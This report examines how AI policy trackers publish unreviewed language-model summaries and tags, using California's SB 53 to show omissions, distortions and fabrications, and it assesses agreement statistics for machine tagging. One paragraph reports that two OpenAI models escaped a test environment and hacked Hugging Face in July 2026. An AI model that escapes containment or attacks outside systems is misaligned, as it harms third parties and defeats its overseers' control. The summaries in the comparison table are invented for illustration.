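# Unreviewed AI summaries in policy trackers and their influence on AI governance

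## What policy trackers do and where language models enter

A policy tracker is a database that collects laws, bills and similar documents and describes each one with a summary, a set of subject tags and a status such as "proposed" or "enacted". Universities, law firms, news organisations and companies that sell legislative data run trackers, many of which now cover artificial intelligence. Some trackers use language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to write parts of their entries, and some publish the machine's draft before a person has checked it. A mistake in such a draft can end up in a research paper, a company's compliance plan or another state's bill without anyone having read the law itself.

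AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, is one of the better documented trackers. It is a public dataset hosted at Georgetown University. Arnold, Schiff and colleagues write in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* that they built it for scholars looking for trends, AI developers trying to work out which rules bind them, and legislators, regulators and local officials, who get "an archive of precedents and potential source material for new AI regulations". They also expect auditors, journalists and advocacy groups to use it. Other trackers are narrower. The law firm Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) covers selected topics in five states, and the California news organisation CalMatters keeps pages on individual state bills.

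Short summaries are appealing because there are so many bills. According to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, state legislators introduced fewer than 200 AI bills in 2023, more than 600 in 2024 and 1,200 in 2025. Engine, an advocacy group for startups, reports more than 1,500 bills in 45 states for the 2026 session in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). Most bills fail, but those that pass still take a lot of reading. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 159 AI laws enacted in 2025 and 109 more by 1 July 2026. On companion chatbots alone, legislators introduced over 100 bills in 2026 and enacted 14, with real differences between them on age verification and parental supervision. A legislative aide would need a week to work out how those bills differ, but only an afternoon with a good tracker.

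Official descriptions of bills are not much help. The official title of California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, is a list of the code sections it adds, followed by "relating to artificial intelligence". LegiScan's *CA SB53* has only that title under the heading "Summary", so a reader learns none of the law's duties there. BillTrack50's *CA SB53*, a commercial tracker entry, has the same title plus a paragraph labelled "AI Summary" that explains what the law requires and of whom. A busy person would rather read the BillTrack50 entry.

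### From a bill to an entry

Arnold and colleagues complain that most trackers leave out essential details of their methods. AGORA's staff publish theirs in the *Documentation* of the Emerging Technology Observatory, the Georgetown group that runs the dataset, so AGORA can serve as a representative example of how a tracker turns a bill into an entry. A language model could do some or all of the work at each step, and "unreviewed" means something slightly different at each one.

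Staff first collect the text of each policy. They search official sites such as Congress.gov and other people's lists, by hand or with saved queries, and keep a copy. Software can do nearly all of this. If nobody reviews the result, nobody has confirmed that the saved text is the current version, and an analysis can be faithful to the text the model received and still be wrong about the law. In August 2025 Stanford Law School posted *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis*, an analysis of SB 53 by the language model Claude, labelled as unedited output. It lists "large developer" and "dangerous capability" among the bill's defined terms. Legislators amended the bill on 5 September, and the enacted law defines neither term.

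Next, a screener decides whether the document is about AI. AGORA includes only documents that "directly and substantively" address the technology, which excludes older general laws, as well as bills that mention AI only in their findings. Screening rules vary widely between trackers, and so their totals do too. For 2025, MultiState counted 1,200 AI bills, while the National Conference of State Legislatures counted 589 aimed at the private sector, according to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026). A model can screen bills by reading each one against the rule. But if it wrongly rejects a bill, the tracker has no entry for that bill, and so nowhere to put a label warning that the output is unreviewed. Human screening at AGORA has a milder form of the same weakness, because a single person makes each decision.

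Staff then split long documents into segments, often along the law's own section breaks. A model or a simple script can do this, but a split can separate a duty from the definitions that limit it. AGORA's tags apply to each segment "standing alone", without regard to definitions elsewhere. If nobody reviews the split, nobody has checked what a reader of a single segment would miss.

Policy trackers use language models most for writing summaries. AGORA's model drafts a summary of each document and each segment, and people revise the drafts later. A summary is "unreviewed" if a model wrote it and no person has yet compared it with the law.

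Tagging is slower for people. AGORA's annotators read each document in full and decide whether each of 77 tags applies. They base these decisions only on operative text, the parts of a law that have practical effect, and ignore preambles and tables of contents. A model can decide on all 77 tags in seconds. An unreviewed tag is harder to judge by eye than an unreviewed summary, because the user sees only "true" or "false" with no reasoning.

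The last steps are human review and publication, though not always in that order. At AGORA, one annotator corrects the draft, then a second, the validator, rereads the whole document and resolves any disagreements with the first. This takes a lot of work. When AGORA launched in July 2024, it had 168 fully annotated documents and another 278 that had passed screening but were still in the queue. A tracker with such a backlog can hold entries until someone reviews them or publish drafts with a label, as AGORA does. It could also have a second model check the first, but then "reviewed" would no longer mean that a person had read the law, and both models may well misread the same passage.

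### Summaries and tags

A summary is free prose, and a tag is a yes-or-no answer to a fixed question. Arnold and colleagues intend AGORA's summaries mainly to help users "skim and sift", and leave annotators a lot of discretion in writing them. Annotators assign tags using a codebook with definitions, examples and keywords, because researchers will count the results. A bad summary misleads people reading about that one law, while a bad tag may end up in a chart of how many laws deal with bias or health care, even if it misleads nobody who looks at the entry.

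Summaries can also show whether a law requires something or only encourages it, which tags cannot always do. AGORA's "Evaluation" tag covers "requiring, encouraging, etc." the systematic evaluation of AI systems, so mandates and suggestions get the same tag. SB 53 obliges developers to disclose certain facts and adds that they are "encouraged, but not required" to go further. A disclosure tag would be "true" for either provision, while a careful sentence can distinguish them.

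### Three errors in one provision

Errors in a description of a law fall into three types. An omission leaves out a condition, exception or duty that a reader needs to understand the law correctly. A distortion misstates the scope, force, actor or status of something in the law. A fabrication adds something that is not in the law.

A short piece of SB 53 illustrates all three. Under section 22757.12(c)(1) of California's Business and Professions Code, a frontier developer must "clearly and conspicuously publish" a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The report lists the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. The limiting condition is in the previous section, 22757.11, which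 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Only very large and expensive training runs reach that threshold.

That wording comes from the copy of the enacted law in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025*. The official text is on the state's legislative website, which is also the source for Public.Law's December 2025 copy of the codified section, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. Legislators do not appear to have amended the section since. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reported only a company's request to extend the law to models still in training. SB 813, another AI law the state passed in 2026, adds a separate chapter to a different code, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*. The threshold may change, because the state's Department of Technology must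 recommend whether to update the definitions by January 2027 and every year after that.

The table has one sound summary of the provision and three faulty ones, which are invented for illustration.

| Version | One-sentence summary |
|---|---|
| Sound | Before or when it releases a new or substantially modified AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a developer must publish a report on its website giving the model's intended uses, restrictions and other basic facts. |
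| Omission | Before or when it releases a new or substantially modified AI model, a developer must publish a report on its website giving the model's intended uses, restrictions and other basic facts. |
| Distortion | Before it releases a new or substantially modified AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a developer must obtain the state's approval of a report giving the model's intended uses, restrictions and other basic facts. |
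| Fabrication | Before or when it releases a new or substantially modified AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a developer must publish a report on its website giving the model's intended uses, restrictions and other basic facts, and executives who fail to do so face up to a year in jail. |

The sound version also leaves out details, such as that developers may redact trade secrets from the report. Whether that counts as an omission depends on the reader. A company's lawyer would want to know about it, but a journalist counting disclosure laws probably would not. The distinction between omission and distortion is also not always clear, since "an AI model" is broader than "a frontier model". If the second summary had read "every AI model, however small", it would clearly be a distortion.

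Nothing in the provision lets the state block a release, so the version that requires state approval describes a different kind of law. A California State Assembly committee analysis said the bill takes "a very light-touch approach that focuses on transparency". The penalty is a civil one, not a jail term. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets it at up to $1 million per violation. It applies only to "large" frontier developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue), and only the Attorney General can sue to enforce it.

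These errors would affect the tags differently. AGORA's annotators tag from the full text, so a bad summary leads to a bad tag only if a person or model tags from the summary, or if a single misreading produces both. In that case, the approval version would probably get AGORA's tag "Access to business opportunities", which covers provisions that make "the right to do business in general" depend on compliance and has "license" among its keywords. It might also lose the tag for disclosure. The jail term would lead to a tag for criminal penalties in any tracker that has one. An invented fine would be harder to spot, because SB 53 does have a fine in another section, so the tag would be wrong for the segment but happen to be right for the law as a whole.

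The omission would probably not change any of AGORA's tags. They cover risks, harms, governance strategies, incentives and sectors, so a disclosure law would get the same tags whether it applied to five companies or five thousand. Only a tracker that tags the kind of model or the size of company covered would show the difference. Comparing summaries with AGORA's tags will therefore miss this kind of mistake.

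A reader who has only the summary is no better placed to notice the missing threshold. Someone who reads about the jail term can look for the clause and fail to find it, and someone who reads the approval version can ask which agency gives the approval. The version without the threshold gives readers nothing to look up, because it is a complete sentence and is true of the companies the law covers. To notice the gap, they would already have to know that the law has a threshold.

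Legislative staff conventionally use phrases such as "as defined" and "as specified" to mark details they leave out. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 applies them to large AI developers and their duties, so a reader can at least tell that there are conditions to look up. But the analysis mentions only large developers in connection with transparency reports, while the statute requires the basic report from every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. AGORA's summary has the same gap, as does the entry in LegiPlex's *California 2025-2026 Regular Session*, which also refers to "AI systems" where the law refers to frontier models. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* correctly stresses that the duty falls on "all frontier developers", but its next sentence lists summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments among the required contents without adding that only large developers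 must include them. People evidently make omissions too, so a fair test of machine summaries has to compare them with human ones.

Missing conditions like these can matter a great deal. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, and anyone who knew the law only from a one-line summary would have expected a report. But the state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Under the definitions in section 22757.11, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. If nobody is hurt, the incident has to meet another test, such as causing more than $1 billion in property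 damage or involving a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

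## What trackers in use disclose about machine-written summaries

Readers usually cannot tell from a summary's wording whether a person has checked it, so they depend on the tracker to disclose who or what wrote it and from which text. AGORA discloses much more than the commercial trackers do, but even its documentation gives no error rate for the summaries.

### How AGORA drafts and flags summaries

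When Arnold and colleagues described the AGORA dataset in 2024, annotators wrote the summaries and staff published records once they were complete. The team planned to keep experimenting with language models to process documents faster. According to the current documentation from the Emerging Technology Observatory, staff now publish a record as soon as it passes screening, the model's draft summary goes into the public dataset once it exists, and people revise it later. Users learn about new laws sooner, but at first they may be reading a summary that nobody has checked. The documentation gives the wait for human review only as "some time".

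The model is an "off-the-shelf" commercial product that the Observatory does not name. The staff wrote its prompts, and it works from the full text of each document. The staff warn that AGORA's saved copies may be out of date, particularly for bills that have not yet become law. The dataset gives the date they saved each copy, so a user can compare it with the date of the bill's last amendment.

Three true/false columns in AGORA show how far human review of a record has progressed. "Annotated?" becomes true when the first annotator has finished, and "Validated?" when the validator has. The third, "Summaries and tags include unreviewed machine output", is true while a record contains a model's text and "Annotated?" is still false. It therefore becomes false after one person's review, before the validator has finished. A user who filters out records flagged in this column keeps those that only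 one person has checked, and has to filter on "Validated?" as well to remove them. AGORA stores segments in a separate table with its own versions of these columns, so anyone who works with segments has to filter there.

Once the flag is off, no column shows whether an annotator wrote a summary from scratch or corrected a model's draft. An annotator who corrects a fluent draft might overlook an omission that they would not have made themselves.

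Filtering out flagged records also changes the sample. The staff have had annotators focus on high-profile or consequential documents, such as adopted rather than proposed policies. Flagged records are therefore probably more often minor or proposed bills, and a researcher who drops them will overstate how much of AI policy is already law.

AGORA's staff do not offer the summaries "as an analytic resource in themselves", so a careful user will read the law before relying on its summary. But errors still matter when people use the summaries only to decide which laws to read. If a draft summary leaves out the only clause on hiring software in a long bill, a person looking for laws on hiring will skip the bill.

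### What supports the claim that the drafts are reliable

The Observatory's staff say they have found the machine summaries "generally reliable and useful". They do not define "reliable", give an error rate or say how many summaries they looked at, though they did publish agreement scores from a small test of human tagging. Their statement still deserves some weight, because annotators' jobs include comparing drafts with the law, and they would notice if most drafts were bad. But "generally reliable" would be a fair description if one summary in five hundred had a serious error, and many people would also use it if one in twenty did.

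According to the documentation, the model "at present" writes only summaries, although the flag's name suggests that models draft tags too. Staff "may" use models for provisional tags in the future. It is less clear what the 77 tag columns contain before an annotator reaches a record, since the documentation gives TRUE and FALSE as the only values. If the columns start as FALSE, an unread law will look like one that addresses no risks or sectors, and anyone who counts tags without filtering will get totals that are too low.

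AGORA's methods may change soon. CSET, the Georgetown research centre that runs the Emerging Technology Observatory, has announced that teams from MIT's AI Risk Initiative and Carnegie Mellon University will join it and Purdue University in finding, screening and annotating documents. The Observatory's own notice, *Announcing Expanded AGORA Collaboration*, adds that the partners will develop "new methods" to add documents faster. That could well mean machine tagging, but neither announcement mentions language models. The notice also describes AGORA's summaries as products of "rigorous annotation and validation processes", which is true only of finished records. AGORA also publishes drafts, which its documentation discloses but the notice does not.

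The MIT team already labels AGORA's documents with a language model, in a separate project. The labels cover risks, sectors, actors and a few other dimensions, and CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) describes them as complementing AGORA's own tags. The public can browse them in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, which has a notice that they come from "an LLM pipeline". The initiative bases its current findings on a copy of AGORA from 23 March 2026. If legislators amended a bill in April, the map would keep the March labels until somebody reran the model.

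### How many records nobody has reviewed

Nobody appears to have published the share of AGORA's records that carry the flag, although anyone who downloads the dataset can work it out by counting the TRUE values in one column. The figure is missing from both the download page for the June 2026 version, Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA Dataset* (2026), and that month's newsletter, Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI innovation and security executive order, Ghana's National AI Strategy, state docs* (2026). The newsletter reports more than 1,000 documents in total and 67 additions in four months. The backlog AGORA had at launch may have grown or shrunk since.

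Researchers who use AGORA do not seem to report the share either. *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (Mathur, Rittner and colleagues, 2026) describes a question-answering system built on 947 AGORA documents and calls the collection "curated". *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) analyses 684 federal documents. Neither study depended on AGORA's summaries. The question-answering system searches the full text of the laws. The federal study used MIT's labels and lists its reliance on a language model's classifications as a limitation. Researchers who fed AGORA's summaries to another model would need to know how many were drafts.

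*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) also reports how researchers extracted its 587 records of legal provisions. They extracted 116 by hand, 373 with a model's help, and 98 with a model's help from translated text, so a model contributed to 80% of the records. A researcher checked every value a model proposed before it entered the dataset. Each model-assisted record also has a confidence flag, and two researchers had to validate those with low confidence. The dataset includes the exact wording of each provision in its original language, so readers can check the coding without having to find the law. Checking every value first is easier for a dataset of 587 records than for a tracker that has to keep up with 50 legislatures, but either could easily report how many records a model helped produce.

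### What commercial trackers promise

Three commercial trackers publish machine-written summaries of most of the bills they cover: State Net (owned by the legal-information company LexisNexis), BillTrack50, and POLITICO Pro (the news organisation Politico's subscription service). Their help pages are partly advertising, so they are better evidence of what the companies do and promise than of the summaries' quality.

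The companies give their models different source material. LexisNexis promises in *Innovation With Integrity* that State Net's summaries come solely from the official text of the measure, without earlier summaries, earlier versions or outside websites. BillTrack50 gives its model the title, the state's summary and the bill text, according to its *AI Generated Bill Summaries*. A state's summary can help a model identify a bill's main point, but if a legislative analyst left out a condition, the model may leave it out too. POLITICO Pro's *Leverage AI-generated Bill Summaries for Faster Information Gathering* does not specify what material its model uses.

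LexisNexis says that restricting its model to the official text makes summaries "factual, neutral, and directly tied to the actual text". The restriction probably reduces fabrication, since the model isn't given news stories or other states' laws to draw on, but it does much less to prevent omissions. A model given only SB 53 could still leave out the computing threshold. The restriction may even cause some omissions, because a bill that amends one section of a code often relies on definitions elsewhere in the code, which the model isn't given.

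The company's two help pages are also hard to reconcile. LexisNexis's description of the feature says a summary may include "key changes from prior law or previous versions", although the model may not consult previous versions. Perhaps the model identifies changes from the underlining and strikethrough that many legislatures use to mark amendments. If so, the quality of that part of the summary depends on whether State Net preserves the markings when it loads the text.

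BillTrack50 is the most candid of the three about accuracy. The company writes that it tested the feature extensively and is "very pleased" with the results, but it does not give them. It warns that it cannot guarantee that every summary is accurate and comprehensive, and tells users to read the full text of bills that matter to them. Each summary has a link for reporting errors, though users are more likely to notice an invented jail term than a missing threshold. The POLITICO Pro page has no statement about accuracy.

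None of these pages mentions anyone checking a summary before it goes online, and the volume makes such checks unlikely. BillTrack50 has summarised every bill in its database, including those from past sessions, and automatically generates another summary for each new version of a bill. POLITICO Pro covers Congress, all fifty states and the District of Columbia, and promises summaries "shortly after the release of bill text".

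Machine summaries don't cover every document, which a user could easily miss. LexisNexis generates them only for bill versions loaded after 16 December 2025 and regulations loaded after 5 March 2026. The text must be between 1,500 and 500,000 characters long, a range the company says covers more than 95% of bills. Budget bills, executive orders, ballot measures and local ordinances get no machine summary. If a bill is too long or too short, State Net shows its "traditional" summary instead, so search results may mix summaries from two different processes. POLITICO Pro doesn't generate summaries for bills under 500 words.

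The summaries are also available outside the trackers' own pages. Anyone can read BillTrack50's summaries without an account, and customers can pull them into their own software through an API, which lets one program request data from another. According to a post on the company's site (Rogers, 2024), they can also appear in map widgets, reports and exports, and on pages that customers share with stakeholders. The company's bill sheets, which are tables of the bills a customer is following, show only one line of each summary until the user clicks on it, so a condition in the second sentence is hidden by default.

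A warning stays with a summary only if whoever reuses the summary includes it. AGORA's flag is a column in the same file as the summaries, so someone who copies only the summary column loses it. BillTrack50 puts its advice to read the bill on a help page, which someone looking at a customer's map may never visit.

### The OECD's incidents monitor

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, marks machine-written text inside each entry of its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The Monitor collects news reports of harm from AI rather than laws, but the OECD built it to inform policy debates. It discloses more about its models than any of the trackers above.

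The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* names the model used at each step. A news service first groups articles about the same event. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini discards events that seem irrelevant, and the larger GPT-4o sorts the rest into incidents, where AI has caused harm, and hazards, where it plausibly could. The same two models then classify each article, and the event gets the most common label. A third model, o3-mini, writes the title, summary, harm type and other details from three of the articles, and checks whether the event duplicates an existing one. All three models date from 2024 or early 2025, so either the OECD still runs old models or the page is out of date.

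The overview does not mention a person reading the finished summary. The OECD writes the summary when it adds the event, but related articles can keep arriving for up to four days, so the summary may never include a correction from a later article. The OECD warns that entries may contain errors and omissions, but its disclaimer is mainly about the news articles, whose accuracy it does not verify. The OECD gives no error rate for its own models.

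A typical entry is OECD's *AI-Generated Legislative Drafts Overwhelm US Congressional Lawyers*. The words "AI generated" appear in brackets after the summary and after a paragraph explaining why the monitor classed the event as an incident. The title and the harm types are not marked, although a model wrote them too.

The paragraph of explanation is useful because a reader could not judge from the label alone whether it was right. In this entry, the model wrote that AI-drafted bills had "directly led to harm", but its list of harms includes the "risk of lawsuits" and "potential unintended legal consequences". Under the OECD's definitions, harm that has not happened yet makes an event a hazard. The drafts had already disrupted the work of congressional lawyers, but the definition of an incident mentions disruption only of critical infrastructure. A reader could reasonably conclude that this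 was a hazard.

### The disclosures compared

The table sets out what the five services disclose. "None stated" means that the pages discussed above do not mention the item.

| Service | What the model reads | Human review | Accuracy statement | Label | Export |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGORA | Saved full text | After publication | "Generally reliable and useful" | True/false flag until first review | Bulk download, flag included |
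| State Net (LexisNexis) | Official text only | None stated | "Factual, neutral" | "AI Summary" | None stated |
| BillTrack50 | Title, state summary, bill text | None stated; users can report errors | No guarantee; read important bills in full | "AI Summary" | API, reports, widgets |
| POLITICO Pro | None stated | None stated | None stated | "AI-generated" | None stated |
| OECD monitor | Three news articles | None stated | May contain errors and omissions | "AI generated" after summary and explanation | None stated |

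"None stated" does not prove that nobody reviews the summaries, because a company may have editors who spot-check them without mentioning it on a help page. These pages also go out of date. POLITICO Pro's help page dates from the 118th Congress, which ended in January 2025, and AGORA's change log has no entry after October 2024. Labels are also not evidence that readers act on them.

Even a complete and current account of a tracker's workflow would not show how many of its summaries are wrong. For AGORA, a researcher could estimate this from public data. The Observatory updates the bulk dataset monthly and numbers the versions, so the researcher could compare the flagged records in one version with the same records after annotation, and count how often annotators had corrected an omission or a distortion. The researcher would have to separate these corrections from changes of style, and the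 count would miss any error that the annotators also missed.

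## How well machine tags agree with human coders

Tags are easier to test than summaries, because two coders either gave the same answer or they didn't. A researcher can have a person and a model tag the same laws separately and count the matches. But most tags don't apply to most laws, so the count can be high even when the model tags poorly. In May 2024 the average finished AGORA record had 10.2 of the 77 tags, according to Arnold and colleagues. A coder who left every tag blank would have agreed with those records on 87% of decisions.

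### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa, the most common correction, compares the agreement two coders reached with the agreement they would have reached by guessing. For a yes/no tag, let A be the share of documents on which they agree, and C the share on which they would agree by chance. Then:

kappa = (A − C) / (1 − C)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* gives chance agreement as C = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), where p is the share of documents to which the first coder says yes and q is the share for the second.

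Gwet's AC1 uses the same main formula as kappa but sets C = 2m(1 − m), where m is the average of p and q, so C can never exceed one half. For a rare tag, kappa attributes most of the agreement on "no" to chance, but AC1 does not.

The table shows three invented cases, each with 100 documents and 90% raw agreement. The last column is F1, which ignores the documents that neither coder tagged. It is twice the number of documents both coders tagged, divided by the total number of tags the two coders applied.

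| Tag | Both yes | Only first yes | Only second yes | Both no | Kappa | AC1 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | .80 | .80 | .90 |
| Rare | 5 | 5 | 5 | 85 | .44 | .88 | .50 |
| Rare, and the second coder never uses it | 0 | 10 | 0 | 90 | 0 | .89 | 0 |

For the rare tag in the second row, each coder applies the tag to 10 documents in 100. Kappa's chance term is .10 × .10 + .90 × .90 = .82, so kappa is (.90 − .82) / (1 − .82) = .44. AC1's chance term is 2 × .10 × .90 = .18, so AC1 is (.90 − .18) / (1 − .18) = .88.

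Kappa can be very low even when coders agree on most items. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) had three people classify 57 clinical trials by whether the trials randomised individuals or whole communities. All three agreed on 84% of the trials, and every one of those was labelled "individual". Kappa was .04, while AC1, another measure of agreement, was .88. Zec, Soriani and colleagues concluded that it would always be appropriate to use AC1.

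The third row of the table is a good reason not to use AC1 alone. A coder who never finds the tag gets an AC1 of .89, slightly more than one who finds half of the first coder's cases. Yet a coder who never finds the tag would be useless to someone looking up every law on, say, hiring software in a tracker, and kappa and F1 both reflect that. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, suggest reporting two or more measures. They also warn against describing AC1 with the verbal scale often used for kappa, on which .61 to .80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". The scale's inventors acknowledged that its cut-offs were arbitrary.

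Rare labels are a common problem in political research too. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) includes four studies in which fewer than 14% of the labels were positive. In each, human coders agreed on more than 85% of the items, but Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa, was below .45. These coders had no training or practice rounds, so a trained team would probably do better.

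### How well AGORA's annotators agree with each other

A model can't reasonably be expected to agree with people more than people agree with each other. Arnold and colleagues measured how well people agree by giving 21 documents of various types and jurisdictions to two separate pairs of annotators. Each pair followed AGORA's normal two-person process, so the test measures agreement between finished records, which is probably higher than agreement between two people working alone.

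The paper reports an AC1 of .83, with individual tags ranging from .43 to 1. It also reports an older measure, Guilford's g, of 91.4, with a lowest value of 71.4. Most likely, the paper's "g" is raw agreement and its "AC1" is really g. With a yes/no tag, the usual formula for g is twice the raw agreement minus one. If 91.4% and 71.4% are the raw agreement, that formula gives .83 and .43, exactly the published AC1 figures. AC1 can't be lower than this formula gives, and it is that low only if coders apply the tag about half the time. Most AGORA tags are much rarer than that, so if the figures are mislabeled, the true AC1 would be higher than .83.

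Raw agreement is easier to interpret here than AC1. If the two pairs agreed on 91.4% of decisions, they disagreed on six or seven tags per document. The median AGORA record had only eight tags, although the test documents may have had more. An AC1 in the .80s is less impressive than it sounds, since a coder who left every tag blank would get about .85 against AGORA's finished records.

On the worst tag, the pairs appear to have disagreed on 6 of the 21 documents. The lowest score among 77 tags will be low partly by chance, and with so few documents the true agreement could be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. The paper does not name the weak tags, so a researcher can't avoid them. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* recommends checking agreement category by category, because an overall figure can hide low agreement in one category.

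Human coders also disagree about simpler things in bills. For *The GELATO Dataset for Legislative NER* (2026), three annotators marked the entities mentioned in 131 bills from the US Congress. Agreement between pairs of annotators, measured by F1, ranged from 66 to 80 out of 100, which the researchers consider high for such a complex list of labels.

### The MIT pilot

Nobody appears to have published a test of how well a model applies AGORA's 77 tags. The closest project is the MIT AI Governance Map, whose machine-written labels cover 24 risks and 14 sectors, among other things. Its categories differ from AGORA's, so AGORA's agreement figures are only a rough benchmark for its labels.

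The project began with a pilot, published in October 2025. According to CSET, researchers from MIT and CSET compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.5, made by Anthropic, and used it to label more than 950 documents. By April 2026 the total had passed 1,000. Hung and colleagues, who include several of the project's members, add that the pilot documents came from several US jurisdictions and that the pilot also compared costs. They call Claude Sonnet 4.5 the "best-performing" model tested. Neither account includes figures for how often the model agreed with the reviewers, or how often the reviewers agreed with each other.

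Six documents are enough to rule out a plainly bad model. Each coder rated 24 risks in each document, making 144 decisions on risks alone, so a model that had misunderstood the task would stand out. The pilot could also show roughly whether the model differed from people more than people differed from each other.

Six documents are too few to show that any particular tag is reliable. If a risk comes up in one document in eight, there is a 45% chance that none of the six will mention it, and then the pilot can't test whether the model would have found it. Even if the model and the reviewers agree on a tag in all six, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 39% (the 95% confidence limit, assuming a random sample). With no disagreements in 21 documents, the limit would be 13%, and it would take 59 to get it below 5%.

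Choosing the winner on the same six documents is another problem because the best of five scores is usually partly luck. The chosen model will probably do slightly worse on the next thousand documents than it did in the pilot.

In the April 2026 update from MIT and CSET, the researchers replaced a five-point rating scale with a three-point one and rewrote the prompts to make the model less overconfident, according to a summary in the newsletter *Learn By Doing With Steven*. Even a good agreement score from the pilot would therefore not apply directly to the labels now online.

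On the new scale, as Hung and colleagues describe it, a risk scores 1 if the document doesn't mention it and 2 if it gets a brief mention, no more than a few sentences, without specific measures. A score of 3, or "good coverage", requires comprehensive measures with clear procedures, typically at least a paragraph. The newsletter describes the three-point scale as more reliable, which is plausible, but some of the improvement would be automatic. If one coder used to give a 3 and another a 4, merging those scores makes the coders agree without either understanding the law any better.

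The scale also mixes length with substance. A one-sentence ban on using AI to set insurance prices would be too specific for a 2 but too short and simple for a typical 3. Two careful people, or a person and a model, could easily score it differently.

### The "governance failure" tag

One of the 24 risks is "governance failure", meaning rules and oversight that are too weak, or too slow to keep up with AI. This is hard to identify in laws because almost every AI law sets up some kind of oversight, and a law that creates an inspector uses much the same vocabulary as one that addresses inspectors' failures. According to the newsletter's summary of the April update, broad terms such as "risk management" tended to make the model apply this tag where it shouldn't.

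The project's public statements about the governance failure tag have changed. In the October 2025 pilot, governance failure was the most covered risk. An older page from the MIT AI Risk Initiative ranks it second, with an asterisk and a note that the model's understanding of the term "is not correct enough", so "we cannot use the conclusion" that it is among the most covered risks. The Initiative's current page lists the same top five in the same order, but replaces the asterisk with a general warning that the model tends towards "over-attribution of coverage when governance-related language is present".

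Neither page has a date, but the one with the asterisk is fairly clearly older, since its address now contains "governance-old". Its ranking matches the current one and not the pilot's, so it probably dates from between the pilot and the spring of 2026. The general warning was online by mid-April 2026, when an archive saved another of the initiative's pages that includes it.

The current warning is accurate but less useful than the old one, which identified the result to ignore. That result is second on the current page, but the warning doesn't name it, so a journalist who copies the top five can't tell that the project once disowned it.

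The researchers reworded the page and also made the scoring rule stricter. Under the new rule, described by Hung and colleagues, a document that only describes governance structures no longer counts. It must explicitly describe how those structures "might fail or become ineffective". This addresses the right mistake and may be why the asterisk has gone. But no one has published a comparison of the labels before and after the rule, and even in the September 2026 study that states it, more federal documents have "good coverage" of governance failure than of any other risk.

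That result could be correct, but it is hard to believe, because laws usually set out what an agency must do and seldom discuss how it might fail. The stricter rule also leaves hard cases, such as the yearly review of definitions that SB 53 requires, presumably because legislators expected the definitions to go out of date. A person could reasonably tag that as addressing governance failure, or decide that the law never explicitly describes one. If people disagree about such provisions, the definition is part of the problem, and a better model won't fix that part.

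The newsletter lists two more weaknesses. The model has trouble separating neighbouring stages of an AI system's life, such as deployment and monitoring, and tends to tag too many of them. It also recognises a sector mainly when the document names it, so it would probably miss a rule that affects hospitals without using a word like "health". No single correction would fix both problems, because the first adds wrong tags and the second leaves out correct ones.

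The MIT AI Risk Initiative describes a fuller validation study as "ongoing". In the meantime, it uses spot-checks to find misclassifications and improve the tool, and asks readers to treat the patterns as indicative. Hung and colleagues still listed more extensive validation as future work in September 2026, and nobody appears to have published results since. Spot-checks are good for finding a recurring mistake like this one, but they can't give an error rate unless the documents are chosen at random and include ones the model left untagged.

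### Evidence from similar tasks

Nobody appears to have published tag-by-tag agreement figures for AI legislation. Researchers have tested models on related material and found encouraging results for simple questions and more mixed results for difficult ones.

The largest of these tests used speeches rather than laws. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of how 33 parliaments discuss AI and work, compared a model with human coders on 728 speeches. The model agreed with the lead coder about whether a speech concerned AI and work on 97.8% of 538 speeches, with a kappa of .947. It found 95.7% of the speeches that the coder considered relevant. These results are easily good enough for a first screening.

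The other 190 speeches were chosen as a stress test, with many borderline cases and rare categories. Agreement on the same question fell to 85.8% and kappa to .679. A different person coded this set, which may explain some of the drop. Still, a tracker's staff could honestly report either kappa, depending on which documents they chose to test. That choice would have affected the score from the pilot's six documents even more.

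The researchers also had the model label how each speech diagnosed the problem and what response it proposed. F1 for the proposed responses was .878 on the main set and .828 on the hard one. These figures leave out speeches that either the model or the coder had judged irrelevant, so they don't count the model's mistakes in judging relevance. They also pool all the labels, so they can be high even if the model does badly on a rare label.

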